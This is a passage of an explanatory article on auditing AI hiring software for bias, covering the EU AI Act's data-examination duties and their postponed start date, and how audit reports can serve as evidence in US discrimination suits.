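The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring the audit of past data that Salem and colleagues recommend. It classes recruitment and selection software as high-risk, so the developer, which may be the employer itself, must examine the training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. The developer must also record what it assumes the data measure, such as whether "rated strong" in a hiring record stands for ability or only for an interviewer's opinion.

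The examination often needs data that European privacy law restricts, such as ethnicity. The Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not share it with anyone else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

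These duties do not yet apply to hiring software. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment in force since July moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Until then, a European employer can examine its hiring record voluntarily but cannot cite a duty under the Act as its reason.

### An audit as evidence in court

Rejected applicants can use an audit report against an employer whether or not it acts on the findings. If the report shows a gap that disfavors women and the employer does nothing, a rejected woman can argue that the employer knew. That can turn a claim about discriminatory effects into one about intentional discrimination, the only kind for which the 1991 Act allows compensatory and punitive damages. If the employer acts on the gap, a rejected man can use the same report as evidence that sex motivated the decision. Lucas told NPR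 that a decision is unlawful if demographic data motivated it even in part.

The June opinion does not remove the first danger. Under the opinion, an applicant must identify the practice that caused the gap and an equally effective alternative that the employer refused. Few applicants could find either on their own, but an employer that has calculated selection rates at each stage and compared several models may already have both in its files. If one of those models predicted performance just as well with a smaller gap, and the employer chose another for no good reason, even the Office of Legal Counsel would count that as grounds to infer discrimination.

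The National Law Review advises employers to run the analysis through their lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege may keep it confidential. Privilege protects what the employer and its lawyers told each other, but the other side can still get the hiring record, and its statistician can quickly calculate the 30% and 20% figures. An employer that wants credit in California for testing its software will also have to disclose the tests. Deleting the hiring record can hurt the employer more than its contents would, since courts may penalize the employer for destroying evidence and it would lose its best defense.

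Lucas also argues that only a company's lawyers and human resources staff should know the race and sex of its employees. An auditor can apply the same rule to applicants by withholding this data from interviewers and whoever makes the next hiring decision. The people who design the new process would then receive only findings about how the old one worked, such as which question was unrelated to the job or which interviewer's ratings did not match anyone else's.
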